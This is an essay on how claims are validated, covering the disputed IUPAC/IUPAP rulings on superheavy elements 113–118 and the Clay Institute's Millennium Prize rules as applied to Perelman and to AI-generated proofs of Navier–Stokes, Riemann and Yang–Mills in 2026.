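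The panel's procedure accounts for the rest of the delay. By the end of 2012 the panel had all the evidence it eventually used for element 118, but it didn't rule until three years later. Hofmann and colleagues blame the practice of setting an arbitrary deadline and then working through every accumulated claim. New experiments appeared in the meantime, and the panel considered them only in part, if at all. Laboratories whose claims were going to fail also lost years they could have spent improving their evidence.

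### Why three atoms won element 113

Dubna and Livermore published their claim to element 113 on 2 February 2004, and RIKEN published its own on 15 October. The Dubna team had fired calcium at americium to make element 115, which turned into 113 by emitting an alpha particle. RIKEN fired zinc (30 protons) at bismuth (83) to make 113 directly, and saw one atom in 2004. It published a second in 2007.

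Barber and colleagues rejected both claims to element 113 in 2011. They called RIKEN's work "very promising", but RIKEN had observed only two atoms, and their decay chains did not agree well. Both chains passed through bohrium-266, which emitted an alpha particle of 9.08 MeV in one chain and 9.77 MeV in the other. The next nuclide, dubnium-262, lasted 41 seconds in one chain and 0.8 seconds in the other before it fissioned. Dubna's chains agreed better with one another, but they led to no known nuclide, and nobody had produced the nuclides in them by a second route.

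Each side then added a different kind of evidence. RIKEN made bohrium-266 directly, by firing sodium at curium, and recorded how it and its descendants decay. A Chinese group at Lanzhou had already made the same isotope from magnesium and americium. In August 2012, RIKEN detected a third atom of element 113. This time dubnium-262 emitted an alpha particle of 8.63 MeV instead of fissioning, and its daughter, lawrencium-258, emitted one of 8.66 MeV. In the sodium experiment, the corresponding energies had ranged from 8.54 to 8.74 MeV and from 8.60 to 8.71 MeV. The third chain therefore ended in nuclides that physicists already knew, so they could count back up the chain to work out that it had started at element 113.

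The disagreement between the chains also mattered less than it had seemed. Nuclei with an odd number of protons often decay to excited states of the daughter, so the energy of a single step varies from atom to atom. The total energy of the first four steps was nearly the same in the first and third chains.

Dubna had far more atoms. A 2013 paper from its collaboration reported 24 chains running from element 115 through 113, and a team led by Lund University in Sweden reproduced them at Darmstadt. But all these chains came from the same reaction, between calcium and americium, so the extra atoms did not show what the atomic number was. The collaboration also tried to use chemistry to identify dubnium-268, the last isotope in its chains, which lasts about a day, long enough to dissolve and separate. The panel thought that chemists did not understand dubnium well enough to tell it confidently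 from neighbouring elements. Dubna later reached element 113 by a second route, through the decay of element 117, but this produced different isotopes from those in the 2004 claim.

The panel gave element 113 to RIKEN on the basis of three atoms, although its paper came eight months after Dubna's. *Names for the new elements 113, 115, 117 and 118* (2016), a press release from JINR, the Dubna institute, credits RIKEN with priority. The reasoning seems right under the 1991 criteria, which ask for proof that the atomic number is new and do not reward quantity. The timing was more awkward, because RIKEN's decisive atom arrived more than two months after the submission deadline of 31 May 2012. Unlike its predecessor, this panel allowed itself to consult later papers on claims already before it. Under the stricter rule of 2011, it might have credited no one with element 113 in 2015.

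### The element 118 that Berkeley withdrew

All of this assumes that the laboratories reported what their detectors recorded. In 1999 a team at Berkeley announced that it had made element 118 by firing krypton at lead. It described three decay chains, which would also have been evidence for element 116. Laboratories in Germany, France and Japan tried the reaction and found no sign of the element, and Berkeley's attempt to repeat it also failed. In 2001 members of the team rechecked the original data files and could not find the three chains in them.

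Berkeley withdrew the claim that summer, and the journal printed the retraction in 2002 (Chapman, 2018, *The oganesson odyssey*). The laboratory investigated and concluded that Victor Ninov, the physicist who had analysed the data, had fabricated the chains, which he denied. Darmstadt, where he had worked earlier, searched its own files and withdrew one of its two 1996 chains for element 112.

The laboratories caught the fabrication before the working party issued its first report on element 118 in 2003, by which time the claim had been retracted. Hofmann and colleagues say that in the other cases where a repeat experiment failed, the claimants had also withdrawn before any panel ruled. A panel would probably have refused the claim to element 118 because so many repetitions had failed. But it worked from papers, where three invented chains look much like three real ones. Finding the fraud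 took someone with access to the raw data and a reason to look.

### What critics said about the rulings of 2015

IUPAC announced the discovery of elements 113, 115, 117 and 118 on 30 December 2015. The journal that published the report on 118 had received it sixteen days earlier and accepted it the day before the announcement. A postscript to IUPAC's *Discovery and assignment of elements with atomic numbers 113 115 117 and 118* (2015) says the reports were published online on 21 January 2016, so for three weeks outside scientists had the verdict without the reasons. IUPAP (2016) posted its own notice on 2 February.

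The physicists' union had not seen the findings before IUPAC announced them. Scientific American's *The Battle behind the Periodic Table's Latest Additions*, reprinted from a 2018 *Nature* feature, reports that IUPAC made the announcement before its own executive committee had approved the findings, contrary to its published rules. Jan Reedijk, then head of the inorganic chemistry division, said he wanted to prevent leaks and that the laboratories were eager for the news. He had seen that the refereeing was complete and gave his approval "in less than an hour".

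Probably no independent expert had refereed the science. IUPAC's executive director, Lynn Soby, told *Nature* that the drafts went mainly to laboratories involved in the discoveries, and then to a committee that checked wording and format. She thought the laboratories were the right place to have the science examined because their staff were the experts in the field. But Vladimir Utyonkov of Dubna, one of those readers, believed that he was only checking facts and figures and that fifteen independent experts were doing the real review.

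Utyonkov also complained that the panel lacked "high-level" specialists in making heavy elements and that its drafts contained numerous errors. His own collaboration had been credited with three of the four elements, so he had little to gain by complaining. A passage in the 2011 report, by a panel with three of the same members, lends him some support. Barber and colleagues call it a "peculiar fact" that, in one chemical experiment, all fifteen fissions occurred in the first 174 hours and none in the next 783. The atoms' average lifetime was 46 hours. If the 174 hours are counted from when the chemists collected the atoms, about 98% of the atoms should have decayed in that time, so one would expect to see no fissions afterward.

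In *Validation of new superheavy elements and IUPAC-IUPAP joint working group* (2016), Cecilia Jarlskog, a former president of IUPAP, argued that chemists lack the competence to validate superheavy elements and that physicists should do it alone. This objection fits the 2015 panel poorly, since four of its five members were physicists. Her complaint that the chemists' union, IUPAC, dominated the process is stronger, because Karol told *Nature* that he had dealt almost exclusively with IUPAC while preparing the reports.

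The scientific dispute concerned elements 115 and 117. Their decay chains did not reach a known isotope either, so the panel again relied on cross-bombardment. Bombarding berkelium with calcium produced element 117, which decayed to moscovium-289, an isotope of 115. Bombarding americium with calcium produced decay chains that Dubna assigned to the same isotope. The decay energies and lifetimes from the two reactions agreed within their errors. *Some Aspects on Identification, Decay Properties and Nuclear Structure of the Heaviest* (2021), a review of the evidence, reports that the panel treated this agreement as the central reason for accepting both elements.

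On the americium side, the match rested on four short chains, in which the atom emitted two alpha particles and then fissioned. Most americium chains are longer and belong to a neighbouring isotope, moscovium-288. *Recoil-α-fission and recoil-α–α-fission events* reports five more short chains among thirty recorded at Darmstadt by the Lund group and its partners. They suspected that some of the short chains also started from moscovium-288 but ended early. If so, the panel was comparing two different isotopes.

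They tested this with the waiting times between decays. Atoms of the same isotope decay after different intervals, but those intervals follow a known distribution set by the half-life. One can calculate how probable the observed wait is at each step in a chain, then combine the results to see whether a set of chains could plausibly have a common origin. *A new assessment of the alleged link* (Forsberg, Rudolph and colleagues, 2016) concluded that the proposed link was "highly improbable". The panel had known of the researchers' doubts since February 2015.

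Utyonkov and a colleague, V. B. Zlokazov, criticized the method in 2017. Forsberg and Leino (2019), in *Comment on 'Analysis of decay chains of superheavy nuclei'*, called the criticism invalid. The *Reply to Comment on 'Analysis of decay chains of superheavy nuclei'* (2019) answered that the Lund method rests on "unclear principles" and contradicts mathematical statistics. The exchange ended there without agreement.

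Another apparent discrepancy could be due to chance. In chains from element 117, roentgenium-281 sometimes emits an alpha particle before the chain ends in fission, but nobody had seen it do so in chains from americium. *Decay spectroscopy of heavy and superheavy nuclei* (2025) reports this alpha decay in two of sixteen element 117 chains at Dubna and both of the two at Darmstadt, or four of eighteen in total. At that rate, four americium chains would all end at roentgenium-281 about 37% of the time.

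Robert Barber, a member of the panel, told *Nature* that he and his colleagues had been "very concerned" about the cross-bombardment but concluded that there was no alternative to this type of evidence. That is a weak defence, because the panel could have waited, as earlier panels did with 112, 113 and 118. It did have other evidence. The alpha energies in these chains varied more than those of elements 114 and 116, as one expects of nuclei with an odd number of protons, which makes it less likely that the atoms belonged to a neighbouring element. Claes Fahlander of the Lund group expects that experiments will eventually support both claims, but he called the approval "premature". Judging by the americium chains, he seems to have been right.

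Many of his colleagues agreed. At a Nobel symposium in Sweden in May 2016, most of those present voted to delay the announcement of the names, and some of the Russian scientists walked out. Another speaker asked the fifty or so researchers whether the panel's findings were "scientifically satisfactory", and very few said yes. The unions published the names in June anyway. Bruce McKellar, then president of IUPAP, admitted to doubts, but most of the people he consulted had told him the conclusions were probably sound, even if some of the analysis was not. Karol said the committee was "extremely comfortable" with its report.

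### The new procedure

The unions approved new rules for validating claims in autumn 2017, and Hofmann and colleagues reprint them in full. Each union's president now nominates three of the six members. All six must come from different countries, and none may work at an institution that is making a claim, whose earlier claims are in question, or that is questioning those claims. Under the last condition, no one who works at Lund could sit on a panel that reopened the claims to elements 115 and 117. Choosing members from outside the claimant countries is now only a preference, which is more honest than the old rule.

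Most of the other changes answer a particular complaint about 2015:

| Complaint | Rule since 2017 |
|---|---|
| Claimants did most of the refereeing | Two co-editors, one from each union, supervise two to four referees before the journal's own review |
| IUPAC announced the result alone and before approval | Both presidents approve the report, and the unions announce it jointly |
| Outsiders could not comment on the ruling | The report is provisional, and anyone may comment for five months |
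| Panels took years | The panel reports annually, and after two years the presidents decide whether it should continue |

Under the guidance that Hofmann and colleagues wrote for future panels, a panel may ask the experimenters for additional information, including the original raw data, and must do so where needed. Experimenters should publish every decay chain separately, with the time of each event, because averages can hide chains that do not belong together. They should also send the panel their paper as soon as a journal accepts it, so that they learn early whether the evidence is sufficient. A paper that reports only a "candidate" does not count as a claim. If a laboratory uses an unfamiliar method, someone must reproduce the result, preferably in another laboratory. Hofmann and colleagues stress this most where earlier attempts at confirmation have failed.

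A laboratory that says nothing during the five months counts as having agreed. There is no separate body to hear an appeal if it objects, because the presidents who approved the provisional report also decide, with advice from their specialist committees, whether to make it final. Jarlskog told *Nature* that she did not think the new rules would change anything. She disliked the equal split between the unions, which the rules keep, although the chemists' union can nominate a physicist.

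The unions can appoint a new panel if published results call an old ruling into question, though an element keeps its name even if the credit moves, as happened with nobelium. Hofmann and colleagues saw little need for new panels. They wrote that every result the panels had accepted was reproduced, before or after the ruling, and called the decisions "extremely reliable". Their group had a stake in the rulings. Chemistry World's *Why the rules are changing in the search for superheavies* notes that five of its six members came from laboratories that had discovered elements, and the sixth was Fahlander. The record is still good, although for elements 115 and 117 repeat experiments have confirmed that the decay chains occur but do not settle the argument over the link between them.

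The next claims will probably concern elements 119 and 120. Laboratories cannot easily make these with calcium beams, because the necessary targets, einsteinium and fermium, are too scarce, so they have turned to heavier projectiles. In 2024 Berkeley made two atoms of livermorium with a titanium beam to test the method for element 120. In January 2025 *Decay spectroscopy of heavy and superheavy nuclei* still described tennessine, element 117, as the last element discovered.

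## The Clay Institute's rules for the Millennium Prizes

Claims to new elements waited years for a ruling because experiments were slow and panels added delays. The Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, deliberately requires a wait of at least two years. In May 2000, the institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven mathematical problems. It has awarded only one of these Millennium Prizes, in 2010, for the Poincaré conjecture. Between September and November 2026, two teams using AI produced proofs that settle two more of the problems, and computers checked every step of both. Unless the institute changes its rules, it cannot award a prize for either before September 2028.

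In *The Millennium Grand Challenge in Mathematics*, Arthur Jaffe, the institute's first president, describes how its scientific advisory board chose the problems. It chose them in private, after Andrew Wiles, who had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, questioned whether a completely open process was wise and urged Jaffe to avoid "mathematical politics". The board generally preferred the simplest form of a question. An expert then wrote the official description of each problem, for example Enrico Bombieri for the Riemann hypothesis and Charles Fefferman for the Navier–Stokes equations. These descriptions serve as the criteria for the prizes, so mathematicians know in advance what they have to prove.

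### From a journal to a decision

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, which its directors approved in September 2018, does not allow authors to send proofs to the institute. Jim Carlson, then the institute's president, told the magazine Communications of the ACM that it did not take submissions because it preferred to spend its money on research. The University of Göttingen, he said, had spent 90 years sifting through thousands of attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem, many of them by cranks.

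The proof has to appear in a qualifying outlet, which normally means a refereed mathematics publication with a worldwide reputation. The outlet must have a named editorial board that people can contact, an editor able to pick suitable referees, and a published refereeing process, and it must be listed in MathSciNet, a database of mathematical literature. The institute keeps no list of qualifying outlets and will not tell an author whether a particular one qualifies. It also will not consider supplementary material from the author, which could cause problems if a journal prints a paper but the computer-checked proof is only on a website.

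After a solution is published, at least two years must pass before the institute asks experts for an opinion. Jaffe explains that refereeing provides an initial check, and that the wait is meant to ensure that mathematicians accept the result first. Carlson told Communications of the ACM that proofs of such major conjectures should face "extraordinary scrutiny", because attempts to prove difficult theorems, including Fermat's, had often been flawed.

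The proof must also win general acceptance among mathematicians worldwide. The institute alone decides whether it has, and may consider articles and books by independent researchers, conferences, awards, and any other evidence of a consensus. It ignores requests to declare a proof's status. According to the rules, such requests should be unnecessary because a plausible solution would be "effectively unmissable to all but the most superficial monitoring". However, the listed signs measure attention better than agreement. A famous proof with a suspected gap would also be widely discussed at conferences, so the institute would have to find out what people there thought of it.

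The institute examines the proof itself only after this. It may end the process there by deciding that the proof does not merit detailed consideration. Otherwise it appoints a special advisory committee of at least three people, including at least two experts in the area of the problem. The committee reports "within a reasonable time", but the institute makes the final decision and need not follow the committee's advice.

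A solution must completely answer the questions in the official description, not closely related ones. The Yang–Mills problem requires a proof that the quantum theory exists and that it has a property called a mass gap, so a proof of existence alone would not qualify. For Navier–Stokes and for P versus NP, a question about the limits of efficient computation, a proof in either direction is eligible. For the other problems, a counterexample can win the full prize if it resolves the question. If it only exposes a special case that better wording would have excluded, its author may get a small award from other funds.

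### Discretion, secrecy and refusals

The institute can relax or remove any of the conditions on a qualifying outlet if experts it has chosen advise that a published solution is probably correct. An author who avoids journals may therefore still be eligible. This power does not extend to the two-year wait, but the institute has sole authority to modify its rules and could shorten the wait by amending them.

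A separate clause on credit says the institute must pay "special attention" to whether a solution depends crucially on insights that someone had already published. The institute may mention the earlier work in the prize citation or recommend that its author share the award. It may also divide a prize among several solvers or their heirs. The clause gives no test for when an insight is crucial, though most proofs of hard theorems depend on earlier ideas.

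The institute does not explain its decisions to the people whose proofs it has evaluated. Records of its deliberations stay closed for 50 years unless its directors and its scientific advisory board agree to release them. If the institute cannot decide whether a solution is correct or who deserves the credit, it may decline to award the prize. It can reconsider a refusal if new information appears, but only after waiting two years from that point. An author who never learned why the institute refused would have trouble knowing what new information to look for.

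This procedure is much more closed than that of the element panels, which published long reports and let laboratories correct factual errors in drafts. The secrecy does less harm than it would in chemistry or physics, because anyone with enough training can check a proof and judge the result without a laboratory's data or the committee's opinion. Secrecy is harder to defend on questions of credit, because the proof does not contain all the evidence and reasonable people weigh earlier work differently. The only prize awarded so far ended in a dispute over credit.

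### The Poincaré conjecture, 2002 to 2010

In 1904 Henri Poincaré asked about three-dimensional shapes in which one can shrink any loop to a point without leaving the shape. The conjecture is that every such shape, if it is finite and has no edge, can be deformed into the three-dimensional counterpart of an ordinary sphere's surface. In 1982 the American mathematician Richard Hamilton introduced a promising method, Ricci flow, which changes a shape's geometry over time so that curvature evens out, much as heat spreads through a metal bar. But parts of the shape could pinch or collapse into singularities, where the flow's equation breaks down, and this halted progress.

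Grigoriy Perelman, of St Petersburg, got past this obstacle. He announced his solution in three preprints, posted online in 2002 and 2003. He showed that singularities form in only a few ways, that one can cut them out and let the flow continue, and that the cuts cannot come faster and faster until the process stalls. Keith Devlin of Stanford, quoted in Communications of the ACM, called the proof "extremely sketchy, even to people who are experts in that particular area".

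| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 November 2002 | Perelman's first preprint |
| 10 March and 17 July 2003 | His second and third preprints |
| May 2006 | Bruce Kleiner and John Lott finish their notes on the proof |
| July 2006 | John Morgan and Gang Tian post a book-length account |
| August 2007 | Morgan and Tian's book appears in print |
| 2008 | Kleiner and Lott's notes appear in a refereed journal |
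| 18 March 2010 | The institute announces the prize |
| 1 July 2010 | News of Perelman's refusal |

These dates come mainly from the prize announcement by the Clay Mathematics Institute (2010). Perelman never submitted the work to a journal, so the waiting period had to run from other people's publications. An earlier version of the rules allowed the advisory board to accept some other form of publication. The 2018 rules require the solution to be published in a qualifying outlet, but they do not explicitly require the solver to write it up.

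Communications of the ACM reported in 2009 that the two-year waiting period had begun when two pairs of mathematicians published their accounts in 2007, and that it had since ended. According to the institute's announcement, Kleiner and Lott's refereed article appeared in 2008, so the period probably began with Morgan and Tian's book in August 2007. It would then have ended in August 2009, about seven months before the award.

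Many people checked Perelman's proof. Kleiner and Lott posted their notes online as they worked, and the Clay Mathematics Institute calls this the first time a public website had helped to verify a result of such importance. A Chinese-American pair and a group of five in Europe also wrote accounts. In the summer of 2006, the International Mathematical Union (2006) reported that top experts had found no serious problems in more than three years of scrutiny, though they had not finished checking. The Union still offered Perelman a Fields Medal, the best-known honour in mathematics, which he declined.

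The institute helped pay for mathematicians to explain Perelman's proof in detail, and Morgan and Tian's book came out in its own monograph series. An arbiter that funds and publishes the evidence it will rely on has a possible conflict of interest, but the risk seems small here because several independent teams reached the same conclusion. Without the funding, Perelman's unwillingness to write for a journal might have delayed the verification much longer.

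A committee of five prominent mathematicians (Simon Donaldson, David Gabai, Mikhail Gromov, Terence Tao and Wiles) then considered the correctness of the proof and its attribution, according to the European Mathematical Society's newsletter (2010). Donaldson and Wiles also sat on the scientific advisory board, which received the committee's recommendation. The three directors, all members of the Clay family, made the final decision. The process had taken seven years and four months from the first preprint to the prize.

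Perelman told Carlson by telephone that he would not take the money, and gave no reason. He did give reasons to the Russian news agency Interfax, which CBS News' *Math Guru Perelman* quotes. The main one was that he disagreed with "the organized mathematical community", whose decisions he thought unjust. He also considered his own contribution no greater than Hamilton's.

The institute's own announcement described Hamilton as the driving force behind the theory of Ricci flow and said that one of his results played a crucial role in the proof. A shared prize would have been defensible, but so was honouring Perelman alone, since Hamilton's programme had stalled at the point where Perelman succeeded. The institute published no reasons for leaving Hamilton out, and if the 50-year rule applies to those deliberations, they will stay closed until about 2060. The institute later used the prize money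 to fund the *Poincaré Chair* (2014), a post in Paris for early-career mathematicians.

### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a three-dimensional fluid flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning develop a singularity. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that blow-up can happen. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents running on a model unavailable to the public found the proof, and Lean, the proof-checking language, verified it. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that the agents worked for 88 hours and that the computing and electricity cost an estimated $10 million or more. Several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute subject expertise.

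*AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* (Howlett, 2026) traces the idea behind the result back to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who developed a method called forcing over several years. The official description of the problem includes a term for an outside force acting on the fluid. Most experts leave this term out because they assume it doesn't affect whether blow-up occurs. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa saw that the force alone might be able to produce a blow-up.

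If OpenAI's proof needs the force, someone interested in a fluid that nothing is pushing could fairly say that the question remains open for that case. This should not affect the prize, because the rules refer to the official description. Fefferman included a term for the force in that description, although most of his colleagues considered it unimportant, and his decision would then have settled a dispute about what the claim means more than 25 years in advance.

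About a year before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University took up the method with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and with Anthropic's models. On 15 August they proved blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. They checked the proof in Lean, but the models' English explanation was barely readable, and they were still trying to understand it when OpenAI announced its result. Howlett reports that Buckmaster alleged that information about their work had reached OpenAI and that its researchers had then completed the work with a single prompt sent days before the announcement. OpenAI denied the allegations at a press conference.

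OpenAI also said that it did not intend to claim the prize. The pseudonymous account theHigherGeometer (2026), on a social network popular with mathematicians, objected that a company worth many billions had heard that someone might have solved the problem, put all its efforts into it, and then declined the reward. In academic mathematics, theHigherGeometer added, a senior professor who hears that a colleague's student is working on a problem has a reason to leave it alone.

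The Clay Institute takes no applications for the Millennium Prizes, and it awarded the Poincaré prize to Grigori Perelman, who had never sought it. OpenAI can decline an award or choose not to publish, but it cannot withdraw the problem from consideration. If other mathematicians publish a full account of the proof, the institute's waiting period can begin without the company's involvement.

It is less clear who would receive the money. The rules refer to "one person" and the "heirs" of solvers, which suggests human beings, and do not mention AI. An earlier version excluded anyone whose published solution did not include a major personal contribution to understanding the field. That exclusion would have been a problem for people who only supervised the agents, but it is not in the 2018 text. theHigherGeometer imagined the prize going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa under the clause on earlier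 insights, since their programme had led to the success and an AI could not receive the award.

The wording supports that suggestion better than it supports a claim by Buckmaster and Alpöge. The clause refers to insights "published prior to the solution", and they had not published their Euler proof when OpenAI made its announcement. Even if Buckmaster's allegation is entirely true, the clause would not cover their work. The institute could use its general discretion to credit them anyway, but it would first have to establish what OpenAI's researchers knew and when they wrote the prompt. The company's logs might contain that information, but nothing in the rules entitles the institute to see them.

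### The Riemann hypothesis and what the institute asks for

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It says that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line, which gives the best possible control over how irregularly the primes are spread. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that the release consisted of a four-page note and source code in Lean, with no paper. The code was about 17 million lines long.

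A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo in Canada, which also found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

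Explaining the proof has been harder than checking it. Rubinstein used three AI systems to help write a guide in the style of ordinary number theory, and by 22 November the draft had reached 265 pages. It derives the hypothesis from one central inequality and two estimates, then reduces the inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. The Lean code contains the whole argument, but the draft does not yet present it in a form that a person could follow from beginning to end.

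The institute's public statements focus on that difference. In its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (11 September 2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute said that the problem had "apparently been settled", hoped for "waves of new human understanding", and called the prize process "deliberately unhurried". In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), it called the announcement of the Riemann proof a moment of "enormous historic significance" and predicted an arduous journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding". The institute conceded that it had devised the rules when computers and formal verification were much less developed, but maintained that the principles still hold and concern "both correctness and the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

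The 2018 rules require general acceptance and do not contain the word "understanding". Until recently the two were hard to separate, because mathematicians could accept a long proof only if some of them had understood it. Now they can be confident that a theorem is true before anyone can explain why. On an ordinary reading, a proof is generally accepted if mathematicians everywhere believe it. The institute also requires understanding, and it is entitled to this stricter reading because it alone interprets the rules. But it announced the reading after the proofs had arrived, and it would be fairer to write the requirement into the rules before the two-year waiting period ends for any of them.

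### The earliest possible awards

As of early December 2026, neither proof appears to have been published in a qualifying outlet, so the two-year waiting period has probably not started. Any projected award date therefore requires assuming when it will start. The dates in the table also depend on the proofs gaining general acceptance within the two years and on the committee stage then taking seven months, about as long as the Poincaré award took after its two-year wait.

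| When the clock starts | Navier–Stokes: two years end | Navier–Stokes: award | Riemann: two years end | Riemann: award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the day of the announcement | 8 September 2028 | April 2029 | 20 November 2028 | June 2029 |
| One year after the announcement | September 2029 | April 2030 | November 2029 | June 2030 |
| After four years and nine months, as for Poincaré | June 2033 | January 2034 | August 2033 | March 2034 |

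To start the waiting period on the day of the announcement, the institute would have to waive most or all of its conditions on outlets and apply the waiver retroactively. The rules do not specify whether it is allowed to do this. September 2028 is the earliest possible date because a committee could in principle report within days. The second row seems more realistic for Navier–Stokes, where mathematicians already knew the general method. For the Riemann hypothesis, a year may be too little time to write and referee a readable proof, although AI systems can now help with both tasks.

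### Whether the wait still serves a purpose

The case for abolishing the wait follows from Jaffe and Carlson's reason for it, which was to give mathematicians time to find mistakes. Experts needed more than three years to become confident in Perelman's proof, but dozens of people confirmed the Riemann proof in about a day. Two of the checkers they used have been formally proved, relative to standard set theory, never to accept a false proof. Another two years of reading is very unlikely to uncover an error that all of these checks missed. If correctness were the only issue, the institute could drop the waiting period for formally verified proofs and keep it for others.

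The institute's reply is partly convincing. It created the prizes to encourage deep new mathematics as well as to learn whether seven statements are true, and a proof that nobody can explain has so far achieved only some of that. But a fixed period is a poor way to ensure understanding, since two years might be far more than Navier–Stokes needs and too little for 17 million lines of code. The publication rule works better. No ordinary journal would print Alpöge's code and few referees would read it, so somebody will have to write an explanation that specialists can follow before the two years can begin. Once a good journal has published that explanation, waiting two more years adds little understanding that the institute could not assess sooner.

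The need to assign credit is a better reason to wait. The institute has to consider whether a solution depends crucially on earlier insights, and it can hardly do so while the structure of the argument is unclear. Rubinstein has made a start by listing the published results that the Lean code relies on, but the list does not show which of them contained the decisive idea. In the Navier–Stokes case, the institute would also need a reliable account of what happened in August and September 2026. Mathematicians who feel overlooked need time to come forward, and an award would be awkward to undo once made.

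Waiting also does very little harm. Mathematicians can use both theorems now, whether or not anyone has received $1 million for them, and OpenAI has said that it does not want the money. The main drawback is that the public may take the lack of a prize as a sign that the proofs are in doubt. The institute could prevent this by stating that a result is correct but that it has yet to decide on the credit. Its rules forbid it to recognise a proof's status on request, but not on its own initiative. The December statement comes close to doing this, since it raises no doubt about the Riemann proof and postpones only the prize.

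## The physicists' committee that checked OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof

The Clay Institute lets mathematicians reach a consensus in their own time, but OpenAI sought out judges for its proof about another Millennium problem, the one on Yang–Mills theory. Five experts checked the proof in secret and accepted it in November 2026. This is the closest precedent for the AGI panel that OpenAI and Microsoft once agreed on, because in both cases an AI company turned to outsiders to judge its own system's work. The five experts had an easier job than the panel would have had, since a computer could check every step of the proof. They still found that the theorem OpenAI had given them differed slightly from the one it had announced.

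### What it means for a theory to exist

In 1954, Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down the type of theory now named after them. *Yang-Mills Exists*, on the physics blog 4gravitons (2026), explains that versions of it describe every fundamental force except gravity. Electromagnetism uses the simplest version. The strong nuclear force, which binds quarks into protons and neutrons, uses a more complicated one in which the force's carriers, the gluons, also act on each other. A "pure" Yang–Mills theory contains only the carriers. Adding quarks to the strong force's version gives quantum chromodynamics.

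Physicists have used these theories for decades, and experiments agree with them. But physicists calculate with approximations and simulations, and nobody had proved that the exact theory behind the approximations makes sense. In one common approach, a physicist replaces continuous space and time with a grid of points, where every quantity is finite, and then makes the grid finer. Roughly speaking, the theory exists if the results approach a limit that obeys the axioms mathematicians require of a quantum field theory. Mathematical physicists had proved this for simpler theories. OpenAI's system proved it for pure Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions, three of space and one of time.

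The mass gap is a separate question, which arises only once the theory exists. The question is whether the theory's lightest particle must have a mass above zero, even though gluons have none. *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами* (Antipov, 2026) describes a related puzzle, that the quarks' own masses account for very little of the mass of ordinary matter. Most of the rest comes from the energy of moving, interacting particles, including the massless gluons. OpenAI did not prove the mass gap, so the Clay Institute's million dollars was still on offer in December.

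### An advisory group, then shepherds

OpenAI had already tried one way of involving outside experts. On 6 October it published hundreds of mathematical results at once. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said that the company had consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent body at Princeton's Institute for Advanced Study, and had used its recommendations about how to release such work.

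According to the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), the group's initial statement began by saying that the leading AI companies should not test advanced mathematical problems on internal models. OpenAI's announcement defended that practice as a way to develop tools for scientists sooner. The company took the group's advice on matters such as citations and revisions but ignored its main recommendation, and the group had no power to stop it.

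Aaronson (2026) pointed out in *The Mathocalypse* that the association's members speak for themselves, not for mathematicians in general. He mocked its complaint that mathematicians had not asked for the work by imagining the mathematician G. H. Hardy making the same complaint to Ramanujan, who was self-taught and sent Hardy unsolicited theorems. But Aaronson also wanted mathematicians and computer scientists to press AI companies to behave better.

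On 26 October OpenAI announced three discoveries. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "raw research data". The company had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand the results. The shepherds recommended a different release plan for each discovery, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Verge.

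| Result | Release plan |
|---|---|
| Mathematics: the Kakeya conjecture, on how little room one needs to turn a needle in every direction | OpenAI published the AI's argument and left mathematicians to organise their own study of it |
| Computer science: a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that no method solves certain problems much faster than brute force | OpenAI would set up an outside group to interpret the result |
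| Physics: the existence of quantum chromodynamics and "completions" of the Standard Model, the theory of all known particles | OpenAI published nothing, and outside experts would decide how to release it |

Most of the complaints were about control. IT之家 reports that many of the researchers who spoke to The Verge wanted their whole field to concentrate on checking the results, and asked why OpenAI was adding a hurdle by choosing the experts itself. The company had annoyed mathematicians three weeks earlier by releasing too much at once, and now annoyed them by holding something back. These complaints are consistent because OpenAI had decided whom to consult both times.

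### What the committee did between October and 25 November

For the physics result, OpenAI approached David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for a discovery about Yang–Mills theory. Gross recruited Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. The Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara, where Gross works, published the committee's first statement, *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*. The statement treats the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory as a "subproblem" of the larger result on quantum chromodynamics and the Standard Model. In it, the committee took responsibility for checking the claim carefully before distributing anything.

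The second statement followed on 3 November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported that they were concentrating on the Lean proof for pure Yang–Mills theory, comparing its definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and its code with the written argument. They hoped to release the Lean proof the following week and promised a full day's notice before any release of AI-produced material. They attached a separate list of the committee's rules and procedures.

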